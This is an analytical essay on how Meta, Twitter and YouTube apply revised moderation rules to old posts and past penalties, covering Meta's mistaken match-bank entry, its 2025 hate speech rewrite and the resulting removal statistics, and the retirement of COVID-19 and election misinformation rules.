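In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user commented on someone else's post with a cartoon. The cartoon resembled the National Police crest and showed three uniformed figures with batons beating a person on the ground. Its motto was "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

Meta removed the comment in January 2022, 16 months later, because the cartoon matched an image that a reviewer had mistakenly added to a bank of images related to criminal organizations. The comment had received three views and no reports. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal, but under its policy on violence and incitement instead. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta concluded that the cartoon broke neither policy and restored the comment, about a month after removing it.

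The bank had also removed identical images posted by other users. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%). So reviewers had decided 210 times that the cartoon was allowed, but each decision restored only one post. The entry stayed in the bank and kept triggering removals. Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure.

Meta had systems to catch such errors. One looked for banked items that had gone viral, and another for items with many successful appeals. Around the time the user's content was removed, the volume of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to the engineering team. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had yet reviewed the entry and taken it out of the bank. Meta then reversed all the remaining removals, along with the resulting feature limits and strikes (recorded violations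 that can lead to account restrictions).

The Board overturned the original removal in September 2022 and recommended that Meta reassess banked items that attract many successful appeals, limit the time between flagging an item for review and removing it from the bank, and publish error rates for banks under each policy. In its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta described an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement on an item after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successes to failures is high enough. Some teams already had it, and Meta expected more to adopt it. Meta refused to publish the error rates, saying that figures for one component would give an incomplete picture.

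By the end of 2025, Meta had changed what happens when nobody responds to an alert. According to Meta, a high volume of matches now pauses enforcement on the item, and if staff don't finish their review within a target time, the pause becomes permanent. If this process had been in place in January 2022 and worked as described, a spike in matches would have stopped the removals even if the engineering team had done nothing. Meta shared the detailed procedure with the Board confidentially, so outsiders don't know the target time or the volume that triggers a pause.

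The cartoon's entry was a mistake under the existing rule, but a policy revision can make many correct entries wrong on the same day. Spike detection helps less then, because each outdated entry might stay below the volume that triggers a pause. A thousand such entries with ten copies each would still cause as many wrongful removals as one entry with ten thousand copies. After a revision, staff would have to review the affected banks without waiting for an alert. Each bank covers one policy or part of one, so they would know where to start.

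Meta's list of symbols associated with dangerous organizations raises a similar problem. The Board has asked the company to audit the list periodically and remove symbols that no longer meet its criteria. At the end of 2025 Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

### Which rule governs old posts and past penalties

Meta removed the cartoon 16 months after the user posted it, long enough for a rule to change several times. A platform therefore has to decide which version of a rule applies to posts that are still up, and whether a revision should undo removals and strikes that were correct under the old rule. It can apply the rule in force at the time of posting, apply the current rule whenever an old post comes up for review, or re-review old decisions.

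When a platform punishes users, it is fairer to apply the rule that was in force when they posted. The Oversight Board holds that rules must be precise and public enough for people to know what is prohibited and act accordingly, which is impossible if the rule doesn't exist yet. But this option requires reviewers to know old versions of the guidance, which is hard when it changes almost daily and a company can lose part of it for three years. Identical posts from different months can also get different verdicts. A match bank would have to store a date range for each entry and check when every copy was posted. If someone shares an old post, the platform also has to decide which date counts.

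Applying the current rule to old posts is simpler, because reviewers need only one set of guidance and a bank needs only one verdict for each item. It also treats identical posts alike and suits rules meant to prevent harm, since a dangerous post can hurt someone today whatever the rule was when it appeared. The unfairness is mainly in the penalties, and a platform can reduce it by removing the old post without giving its author a strike.

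Neither option helps a user whose post was removed last year under a rule that the platform has since dropped. Someone has to review the past decisions again. As with old training labels, this is much easier when the rule has been narrowed, because only the removed posts need another look. At 400 decisions a day, the upper end of what Newton describes, one reviewer would need 2,500 working days to check one million removals, and a site with 1,000 reviewers would need two and a half. At 92% accuracy, they would get about 80,000 wrong. If the rule has been widened, the platform would need classifiers to search the posts it left up.

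Criminal law also treats wider and narrower rules differently. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty whose free speech article the Board applies to Meta, forbids punishing people for acts that weren't crimes when they committed them. It also entitles offenders to a lighter penalty introduced later. Article 15 doesn't bind platforms, but its reasoning applies reasonably well to strikes. A wider rule shouldn't create strikes for old posts, and a narrower rule should cancel active strikes for posts it now allows. A platform can object that the user knowingly broke a rule that applied at the time, but that argument is weaker if the platform now considers the old rule a mistake than if circumstances have changed.

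Meta's published explanations of its procedures don't fully explain how a rule change affects older posts. Meta says staff can choose whether a match bank scans existing content, so old posts may or may not be checked against it. Its account of reviewer training gives the order of training, publication and enforcement but doesn't address posts made before a change. In the Öcalan case, the Board quoted the version of the standard in effect when Facebook enforced it, although the company had updated the text before the decision came out. The Board again faced the question of which version to apply in its 2025 rulings on posts made before Meta revised its hate speech policy. That year, YouTube offered some creators banned under discontinued misinformation rules a chance to return.

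A platform can only undo decisions that it can find. Meta could reverse every removal of the Colombian cartoon, and the resulting strikes, because they all traced back to one entry in one bank. But it couldn't even count how many posts it had removed for lack of the Öcalan guidance, because its records didn't link those removals to the missing exception.

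## Hate speech rules: changing who is protected and what counts as an attack

A hate speech rule names the groups it protects and describes what counts as an attack on them, and a platform can revise either part. Platforms also change how actively their systems look for violations, sometimes on the same day they change a rule's wording. A narrower rule and weaker detection both reduce removals, so a fall in removals is not enough to tell which one caused it.

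### Earlier revisions

Facebook widened its rule in October 2020 to ban posts that deny or distort the Holocaust. It warned that enforcement would take time because it first had to train its reviewers and systems. An Instagram user had posted a meme denying the Holocaust a month before the ban, and it was still up when the Oversight Board took the case in 2023, despite several user reports. The Board's ruling *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) cites the case as an example of underenforcement, though one post is not enough to tell how common such misses were.

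That same autumn, Facebook changed its detection without changing the rule. The Washington Post reported in December 2020, based on internal documents, that the company had reweighted its hate speech systems toward the attacks it considered most harmful. The systems stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Such comments still broke the rule, and users could still report them, but to the people posting them the change would have looked much like a narrowing of the rule.

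In April 2023, Twitter narrowed its rule by deleting a line, in place since 2018, that prohibited deliberately misgendering transgender people or "deadnaming" them, which means using the name they had before transition. Little is known about enforcement afterwards, because the company published no full global transparency report until September 2024. Elon Musk, who had bought the company six months before the rule change, had also fired its moderation teams, according to Christopher in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*. Even if removals of such posts fell, outsiders couldn't tell whether the deleted line or the firings were responsible.

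### What Meta rewrote on January 7, 2025

Meta renamed its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and kept the basic definition. The public text of the rule, *Hateful Conduct*, defines it as direct attacks against people on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Meta kept the same list of protected groups but changed how much people may say about some of them.

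The policy sorts attacks into two tiers, and migrants and refugees are protected only from Tier 1, the more severe. As the Oversight Board explains, Meta moved allegations of less serious crimes from Tier 1 to Tier 2. This made little difference to ethnic and religious groups, which are protected from both tiers, but migrants lost their protection from these allegations. "Most migrants are thieves" broke the rule on January 6 and was allowed a day later, while "most migrants are rapists" still breaks it. Someone comparing the old and new lists of banned attacks could easily overlook this change, since the policy still bans calling a group thieves.

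Meta's new policy also allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", as quoted in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), a note for a project that tracks changes to platforms' terms. The change permits posts that call gay people mentally ill, even though sexual orientation is still a protected characteristic. The exception doesn't cover the same accusation against a religious or ethnic group.

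Meta also changed its stated reasons for the policy. According to Ocean State Media's *Meta Rolls Back Hate Speech Rules as Zuckerberg Cites ‘Recent Elections’*, Meta deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates intimidation and sometimes promotes offline violence. It added an explanation that people use insulting language or call for exclusion when they discuss political and religious topics, and that its policies allow room for this. Such statements don't decide cases directly, but they can influence how people interpret the rest of the rule. Some Oversight Board members later cited the new explanation in arguing to leave a post up. The bans on slurs, Holocaust denial and blackface remained.

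The rewrite narrowed the rules for the posts it affected. Its full extent is harder to establish because, as The Independent pointed out, the public text only summarises the more detailed rules that moderators use. Comparing versions of the public text can also mislead. For example, the change log showed a reference to "Black people as farm equipment" as deleted, but Meta had moved the phrase to another bullet point.

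Meta published the new text on a Tuesday, before reviewers had learned the details. Employees and contractors began to find out on Thursday what it would mean in practice, according to Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*. Under the procedure Meta described in 2021, reviewers received two weeks of training before a policy change was published.

### The change in detection

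On the same day, Meta announced that its systems would keep searching for illegal and high-severity violations but that it would rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then audited its automated systems, turned off those that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals, and raised the thresholds for removal. In some cases it also required several layers of review. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the result as a trade-off in which "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts, as Christopher reports.

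A platform can quickly comply with a narrower rule by turning off its classifier, which stops removing newly permitted posts without retraining. But posts that both the old and new rules forbid then stay up unless someone reports them.

According to *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025), Meta's new hate speech rule applied worldwide at once, while the enforcement changes were to spread beyond the United States later. For a time, other countries had the new definition with detection closer to the old system. Comparing their removals with those in the United States could have separated the effect of the new rule from that of the enforcement changes, but Meta's quarterly removal counts are worldwide totals.

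### Why removals fell by 79%

Facebook removed 5.8 million items as hateful conduct in the last quarter of 2024. In the first quarter of 2025 it acted on 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). By the third quarter the number was 1.2 million, 79% lower than in the last quarter of 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* gives the first and last figures in its coverage of a July 2026 hearing of an Australian royal commission on antisemitism. When the commissioner asked for a plausible explanation of the fall, Meta's policy director Benjamin Good replied, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate." He added that relying on reports is less prone to over-enforcement.

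Three quantities determine the number of removals:

removals = V · r / p,

where V is the number of posts that break the rule in force, r is recall and p is precision. Narrowing the definition lowers V. Searching less lowers r, and making fewer mistakes raises p.

Precision is the only one of the three with published figures. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which puts precision between 0.8 and 0.9. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was a little over 0.9 on Facebook. If precision for hateful conduct matched these averages, the product V · r still fell by 77% to 79%. Fewer mistakes therefore explain very little of the drop in removals. Even if a fifth of the old removals had been mistakes and Meta had eliminated every one, removals would have fallen by only 20%.

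The rest came from a mix of a narrower definition, weaker detection and changes in what people posted. If V and r fell by the same proportion, each fell by a little over half, but a large fall in one and a small fall in the other would produce the same total.

The timing suggests that changes in detection caused the decline in removals. The new definition was in force for all but six days of the first quarter, yet removals fell by another 65% between that quarter and the third. A changed definition should have most of its effect as soon as the system applies it, whereas Meta adjusted its detection over several months. However, the classifiers may not have fully applied the new definition at first and may have kept removing newly permitted posts through the spring, which would produce a similar decline.

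Meta also reported fewer removals across a range of other policy areas in the first quarter, and it found a smaller share of violations before users reported them. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* cites figures that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took from Meta's transparency reports. Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports of harmful content rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

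### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals

Meta said it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Engadget noted that the company hadn't explained how it calculated that figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% "on a weekly basis".

If these are counts of mistakes, 79% fewer removals would mean 79% fewer mistakes even if the error rate stayed the same. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, similarly objected that the reduction was a byproduct of less proactive enforcement.

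Precision avoids this problem because it is a rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. At the end of the first half of 2026, they were about 91% and 92%. Facebook's precision improved by one to eleven points from the December 2024 estimate, but that estimate left out large spam attacks, so the figures may not cover the same kinds of removals.

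Meta's global precision figures also combine all of its rules. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook removed 366 million items as spam, more than a hundred times as many as it removed for hateful conduct. If the combined figure includes ordinary spam, the hateful conduct systems could be wrong most of the time without noticeably changing it. An outsider therefore can't use global precision to check whether these systems have stopped applying the old definition, and would need a separate figure for hateful conduct, measured by people using the new policy text.

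Wrongful removals (false positives) more than doubled "during a very brief period" late in 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to a bug and reports that the rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent that quarter. Meta didn't say how long the period lasted or which rules were involved. The effect on a quarterly average could be small. If wrongful removals doubled for one week out of thirteen and correct removals stayed level, a precision of 90% would fall to about 89.3% for the quarter. Because Meta traced the rise to a bug, it isn't evidence that classifiers lagged behind a revised rule.

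### Bullying and violent content

The January rewrite concerned hate speech. Meta's definitions of other harms stayed much the same, so its figures for them give a rough idea of the effect of weaker detection. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose much more.

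| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers, which changed how they label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

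Meta again reported an increase for the second quarter of 2025 and attributed it to changes it had made to reduce mistakes. It responded with measures that included better enforcement guidance. The fall at the end of 2025, after Meta adjusted its detection technology, is further evidence that detection affects how much violating content people see.

In the third quarter of 2025, the people labelling the samples began to work differently, which Meta said was the main reason for a rise in measured bullying. Meta also planned to use AI tools to measure prevalence from the first half of 2026. Each change may make the measurements more accurate, but it also makes them harder to compare with those from before January 2025, so the table doesn't show that violent content tripled.

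### The Oversight Board's April 2025 rulings

On April 23, 2025, the Oversight Board published decisions in 11 cases, its first to consider the January changes. Its overview of the rulings, *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, criticises Meta for announcing the changes hastily, departing from its regular procedure, and sharing nothing publicly about whether it had first examined the effects on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess how the new rule might harm LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and people in countries outside the West. The Board was also concerned that less automated detection could have uneven consequences, especially in countries in armed conflict or another crisis.

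Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), a case page that the company updated with its reply in June 2025, states that Meta had assessed the risks beforehand and taken account of mitigations, such as its other policies and user reports. The cases give some reason to doubt user reports as a mitigation. Eleven users had reported the two anti-migrant posts that the Board examined, but Meta didn't prioritise their reports for review, and nobody told them this.

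The posts in these two cases dated from before the European elections of June 2024. The Board noted that Meta applies an updated policy to everything on the platform, regardless of when it was posted. The Board therefore assessed both posts under the rule in force when they were posted and under the revised rule, and reached the same verdicts under each.

One post, from a Polish party alliance, used the word "murzyn" for a Black man. A majority of the Board considered the word a slur. Meta had decided against adding it to its Polish slur list in 2023, partly because its similarity to other words could lead to wrongful removals. After the ruling, Meta began reassessing the word.

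The other post, from a German page, said that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists" among its immigrants. Tier 1 still bans calling migrants sexual predators, but only if the attack covers more than half the group. Meta's internal guidance tells reviewers to leave a post up when this is unclear, so Meta allowed it. The majority read a statement without "some" or "too many" as a claim about immigrants in general, and asked Meta to reverse the presumption. This would have widened the rule considerably without changing the text of the public policy. A minority replied that it would burden users with explaining themselves, and Meta agreed with them and refused.

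The majority ruled that both posts should come down. In other cases the Board upheld Meta's decisions to leave up two videos that misgendered transgender people and two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. It ordered the removal of three posts that advocated violence during the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom. None of the outcomes depended on the January rewrite, so the rulings didn't test the sentences whose status it had changed, such as "most migrants are thieves".

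While examining the anti-migrant posts, the Board also found that Meta had enforced the December 2023 version of its hate speech policy worldwide for many months while publishing it only in US English. Users elsewhere saw an outdated translation by default, so they could read the policy in their own language and still not know which rule applied to them.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's study

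In June 2026 the Center published a study that tried to measure how abuse on Facebook had changed. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the January changes. They classified the comments with two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, checked results by hand, and reported an accuracy of about 79%.

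The researchers judged both periods by Meta's current policies, according to Wired's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. Using one standard throughout is sensible because the change of definition can't by itself alter the counts. But it also means the study leaves out whatever the old rule banned and the new one permits.

Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. Ynet gives figures for each category and for the whole sample, which grew from 2.2 million comments to 5.6 million. The last column of the table divides the growth in each category by the growth in all comments.

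| | Before | After | Growth in number | Growth as a share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | |
| Abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 1.0 times |

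Lawmakers received about four times as many threats, and the number matters more to them than the share of comments that were threats. But most of the increase came from the growth in comments. Bullying grew in exact proportion to the sample. Threats and hateful conduct became about 70% more common per comment, and changes in moderation are a plausible cause of that part of the increase.

According to Ynet, the number of comments grew because Meta had also stopped limiting political content in users' feeds and begun to recommend it. Meta's decisions may therefore account for much of the total increase, through what it showed people as well as what it stopped removing. The periods also differed politically, since the first included a presidential election and the second included the opening months of a new administration. Without a comparison group, such as replies to the same politicians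 on a platform that hadn't changed its rules, the study can't separate these influences.

The 79% accuracy figure probably refers to flagged comments, or to a test sample with far more abuse than usual, rather than to all comments. The models labelled about 102,000 of 7.8 million comments as abusive, or 1.3%. A 21% error rate across all comments would mean 1.6 million errors, many times the number flagged. If the error rate among flagged comments was similar in both periods, the growth ratios would still be about right, although the counts would be too high.

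Meta questioned the conclusions and said it couldn't comment fully without reviewing the research in detail. It also cited its own data, in which the prevalence of hate speech remained stable throughout 2025. Many of the comments the Center had highlighted disappeared from Facebook shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules, in which case they had stayed up because Meta failed to detect them, not because of the new definition.

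Studies by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, support the same conclusion but have their own weaknesses. One, reported by the Jerusalem Post in 2025, analysed 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and found nearly five times as much antisemitic harassment after the rollback. The comments dated from January 1 to April 7, so at most six days of the data came from before the rollback. In April 2026 the League reported that Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content that League researchers had flagged. Meta replied, in Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*, that it had removed over two thirds of the flagged posts and accounts before the report was published, and that some of the others broke no rule. Both figures can be correct if most of the removals came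 after the League's test had ended.

### Why prevalence can't settle the dispute

In November 2026, when reporters asked about hate speech around the US midterm elections, Meta repeated that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". This can be true alongside the Center's findings, because tens of thousands of comments aimed at 100 politicians are too few to noticeably change a figure that covers all content views on the platform.

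The change in definition is a more basic obstacle. Let a be the share of views that go to posts banned by both versions of the rule, and b the share that go to posts banned only by the old version. Before the revision, the published prevalence was a + b. Afterwards it is a, however many people see the second group of posts, because the people labelling the sample no longer count those posts as violations.

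Suppose that before the revision, 100 of every million views went to posts that both versions of the rule ban, and another 100 went to posts that only the old version bans. Prevalence was 200 per million, or 0.02%. If the numbers a year later are 150 and 400, the published figure, which now counts only the first group, falls to 0.015%, while views of content that the old rule banned rise from 200 per million to 550.

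If prevalence stays flat after a rule is narrowed, views of content that is still banned have increased, unless the newly permitted posts had attracted very few views or the labellers were still using the old rule. In this example, if the figure had stayed at 0.02%, views of posts that both versions ban would have doubled, from 100 to 200 per million. Outsiders can't tell from Meta's published figures which of these explanations is correct.

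A survey of users can measure harm without relying on the company's definition. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey by three advocacy groups of 7,000 people, mostly women and LGBTQ users. The survey was conducted only after the change, so it depends on people's memory of what they saw before, and it didn't sample users in general.

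A better test would be to label the same posts under both versions of the policy, as Pinterest's specialists do with their reference set. If Meta's staff also judged part of each prevalence sample under the policy in force on January 6, 2025, the company could publish a continuous prevalence series for everything that policy banned.

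## Misinformation rules that follow changing evidence

A reviewer relabeling a hate speech post under an older policy mostly needs the post and the text of that policy. Judging whether a post is misinformation also requires facts from outside the post. For example, whether "COVID-19 is man-made" counts as misinformation depends on what investigators know about the origin of the virus, so the label for the same sentence can change as they learn more.

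The verdict y on a post can be written as

y = f(x, r, e),

where x is the post, r is the rule, and e is the evidence or official advice that the rule relies on. A hate speech revision changes r. With misinformation, e can change while x and r stay the same, and the old label then expires. This is concept drift, but it is neither policy-driven drift nor language drift.

When Meta (2022) asked the Oversight Board for advice on its COVID-19 rules, it said that nobody could write a complete list of misinformation because facts often change from day to day. It did, however, write a list for the pandemic. Its general rule covered a claim if, during a public health emergency, a health authority judged that the claim was false and could contribute to imminent physical harm. By 2022, 80 claims on the list met this test.

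Meta's staff usually found a claim on the company's platforms and asked an authority about it. The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* describes one exchange in which Meta asked whether COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority answered that there was no evidence of this, but mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination. A small change in wording, or a few new studies, can therefore change whether a claim counts as misinformation.

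Platforms stop banning claims as misinformation for different reasons. A company may take one claim off its list of banned claims because the evidence has changed. The whole list may lapse when the emergency that prompted it ends, even if every claim on it is still false. Or the company may repeal the rule because it no longer wants to enforce it. Only a change in the evidence suggests that earlier removals were based on factual mistakes.

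### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

Before the pandemic, Facebook removed health misinformation only in particular cases, on the advice of local experts. On January 28, 2020, it adopted a policy of removing whole categories of false claims worldwide. According to dated updates to Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a post by a Facebook vice president, the company began removing the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" on February 8, 2021, along with several claims about vaccines. It stopped removing the origin claim 107 days later, on May 26, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin and consultation with public health experts. Facebook didn't say that the claim was true, and it kept the general policy.

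Facebook said in February that it would start enforcing the longer list immediately and expand enforcement over the following weeks. Before it had Few-Shot Learner, which it used on vaccine posts later that year, Facebook needed around six months to automate a new rule. At that pace, the ban would have ended before a classifier for this claim was ready. Facebook may have extended its existing systems for other COVID-19 claims, but it didn't say what it switched on in February or off in May.

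Copying fact-checkers' judgments to duplicate posts creates another problem. When a fact-checker rated a story false, Facebook used similarity detection to find duplicates and put warnings on them. In April 2020 it labelled about 50 million posts based on about 7,500 articles, or nearly 6,700 posts per article. If the evidence behind one article changes, thousands of warnings become outdated. The May 2021 announcement covered only removals and didn't mention existing warnings.

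It also didn't mention restoring posts or cancelling strikes, which could make an account lose recommendations and advertising income. Facebook hasn't published the number of posts it removed for claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. Meta removed 27 million items from Facebook and Instagram as COVID-19 misinformation between March 2020 and July 2022, and restored 1.3 million on appeal, or about 5%. That share isn't an error rate, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity.

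The Oversight Board found that Meta had changed its position on at least one other claim, about the disease's mortality rate. The page listing the banned claims had no change log, so users couldn't easily tell when Meta had added, changed or removed an entry.

Most of the list, however, ended because the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the global emergency over on May 5, 2023, so the first of Meta's three conditions no longer held. A June 16 update to Clegg's *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* (2022) announced that the rules would no longer apply globally but would continue in countries that still had an emergency declaration. Detection also changed in those countries, where Meta would act when it was "made aware" of a violation, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*.

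The Board had asked Meta to reassess each of the 80 claims. Meta declined because the recommendation assumed an emergency that had since ended. Users whose posts it had removed therefore never learned which claims the company still considered false. Meta had also told the Board that enforcing the rule country by country was "operationally infeasible", but within months it adopted a limited version of that approach.

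### YouTube's rules and its offer to banned creators

YouTube began removing COVID-19 misinformation in February 2020 and had taken down about 200,000 videos by October, when it extended the rule to claims about COVID-19 vaccines. These details come from employees' testimony quoted by Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, in a letter to YouTube's chief executive. The company changed its vaccine policy again in late 2021.

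An earlier version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* banned a long list of statements about COVID-19, including denials that it existed, recommendations of ivermectin or hydroxychloroquine for it, and claims that it couldn't spread in certain climates. YouTube announced the end of several COVID-19 rules in 2023 and has since retired the rest, citing the "reduced burden of disease". That reason concerns the harm the claims might do, not whether they are false.

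Some claims remained banned after these rules were retired. YouTube's current policy still bans claims that an approved vaccine causes death or infertility, and this ban appears to cover COVID-19 vaccines. YouTube therefore can't relabel every old COVID-19 violation as allowed.

In December 2020, after the deadline for states to certify their election results, YouTube banned false claims that widespread fraud, errors or glitches had occurred in past US presidential elections. It ended the ban on June 2, 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos. In *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*, YouTube still called the claims false but argued that removing them could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. When Axios asked how YouTube had reached that conclusion, a spokesperson pointed to the announcement (*Scoop*, 2023).

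YouTube kept its ban on false claims that could discourage people from voting. In Fox 26 Houston's *YouTube policy change*, John Wihbey, a researcher at Northeastern University, said this could be hard to enforce because someone could argue that voting is pointless and cite 2020 as the example. YouTube began allowing the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, but presumably not if the speaker added "so don't bother voting." YouTube didn't explain how it changed its detection or announce that it would restore the videos it had removed.

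Some YouTube bans remained in place after the platform dropped the rules behind them. In September 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube would offer a chance to return to "all creators" whose channels it had terminated for repeatedly violating COVID-19 and election rules that were no longer in effect, according to MLex's *Google to reinstate YouTube accounts banned over Covid, US election claims* (2025). Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025) reports that the programme opened on October 9.

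YouTube says that creators accepted into its programme for terminated channels get a new channel without their old videos or subscribers, and have to qualify for advertising income again. They may upload old videos that comply with the current rules. Creators can't apply until a year after their termination, and YouTube considers how severe or persistent their violations were and whether their conduct, on or off the platform, may cause harm. The programme is also open to some people banned under rules that still exist.

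An appeal offers more, because a creator who wins gets the old channel back. YouTube judges appeals by the policy in force when it hears them, but accepts them only within a year of termination. A creator banned for election claims in March 2021 would have lost the right to appeal in March 2022, more than a year before YouTube dropped the rule. One banned for the same claims in January 2023 could have appealed that summer and, if YouTube was already applying current policy to appeals, recovered the channel.

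YouTube hasn't said how many creators have applied or how many it has accepted. Its help page still describes the programme as a pilot that is rolling out gradually and that some eligible creators can't see yet.

### Twitter stops enforcing its rule

Twitter broadened its rules in March 2020 to cover posts that contradicted official COVID-19 guidance. In May it began labelling misleading posts that it judged less dangerous, including posts made before the announcement (Twitter, *Updating our approach to misleading information*). Because the old posts stayed up, labelling them avoided some of the unfairness of applying a new rule retroactively.

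Twitter next addressed vaccine claims. According to its *Updates to our work on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021), staff would first label posts by hand, and their decisions would then inform automated tools, starting with posts in English. Twitter introduced strikes at the same time, with two or three locking an account for 12 hours, four locking it for a week, and five or more leading to permanent suspension. From January 2020 to September 2022, Twitter suspended more than 11,000 accounts under its COVID-19 rules and removed nearly 100,000 pieces of content, according to figures cited by Poynter.

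Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID misinformation policy on November 23, 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. Users discovered this the following Monday from a single sentence added to Twitter's site, according to GBH's *Twitter will no longer enforce its COVID misinformation policy* (2022). Twitter cited no new evidence about the virus or vaccines. It left the old announcements online and added a banner to say it no longer enforced the policy.

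The New Daily's *Twitter ditches COVID-19 misinformation policy* (2022) reported that it wasn't clear which measures Twitter would drop. Twitter's one-sentence notice didn't mention the labels already on posts, the automated tools trained on them, or accumulated strikes. Accounts could no longer earn new strikes under the rule, but those already suspended for reaching five would stay suspended until someone reinstated them. According to The Week's *Twitter ends its COVID misinformation policy*, Musk had promised to restore some banned accounts, but his promise wasn't specific to people suspended under the COVID-19 rule.

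### How evenly platforms enforced the rules

Outsiders had little data to check enforcement with. New America's *A Year Into the Pandemic, We Still Don’t Know* found that only TikTok and Twitter had published any figures by early 2021. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content*, a later peer-reviewed study, points out that many people assumed, without evidence, that removals and suspensions were effective.

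*Examining how various social media platforms have responded to COVID-19 misinformation* (2021) analysed the guidelines and announcements of 12 platforms. Most said they prohibited COVID-19 misinformation, and Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter had largely consistent responses. The others differed in what they banned, how they decided and what they did about violations. The study didn't test whether any platform enforced its rules.

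The best evidence from Meta on enforcement across languages is indirect. The company had classifiers for its COVID-19 rule in 19 languages, while its fact-checking partners worked in more than 60, so more than 40 languages had fact-checkers but no classifier for this rule. The Oversight Board asked Meta for data by region and language but received only partial answers.

Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, a 2026 investigation with the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, is a more direct test. The two organisations reported more than 300 French and Spanish videos containing climate misinformation. YouTube never answered, and TikTok restricted a small minority and reversed none of its decisions on appeal. This is strong evidence that reporting such videos in those languages achieves little, but the investigation had no matching set of English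 videos, so it can't show that English speakers fare better.

Near-identical posts are hard to compare because Meta deliberately treated some of them differently. It banned the statement that vaccines cause autism but allowed the question "Do vaccines cause autism?" It also allowed obvious jokes about cures and some accounts of personal experience. An auditor who matched posts by wording alone would count many correct decisions as inconsistent. Meta's list also included both the narrow claim that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G equipment and the much broader one that distancing doesn't help prevent the spread of COVID-19. The Board thought Meta should know which claims had produced systematic errors, but Meta hasn't published an error rate for each claim.

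Meta told the Board that it had no general prevalence figure for COVID-19 misinformation, partly because the definition kept changing. It did measure prevalence over three weeks in March 2022, when COVID-19 content made up 1–2% of views of Facebook posts in the United States. About 0.1% of those COVID-19 views involved violations, or 10 to 20 of every million views of Facebook posts. There is no comparable figure from before the policy, so these numbers can't be used to determine whether removals had reduced the problem.

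### How often to revise the list

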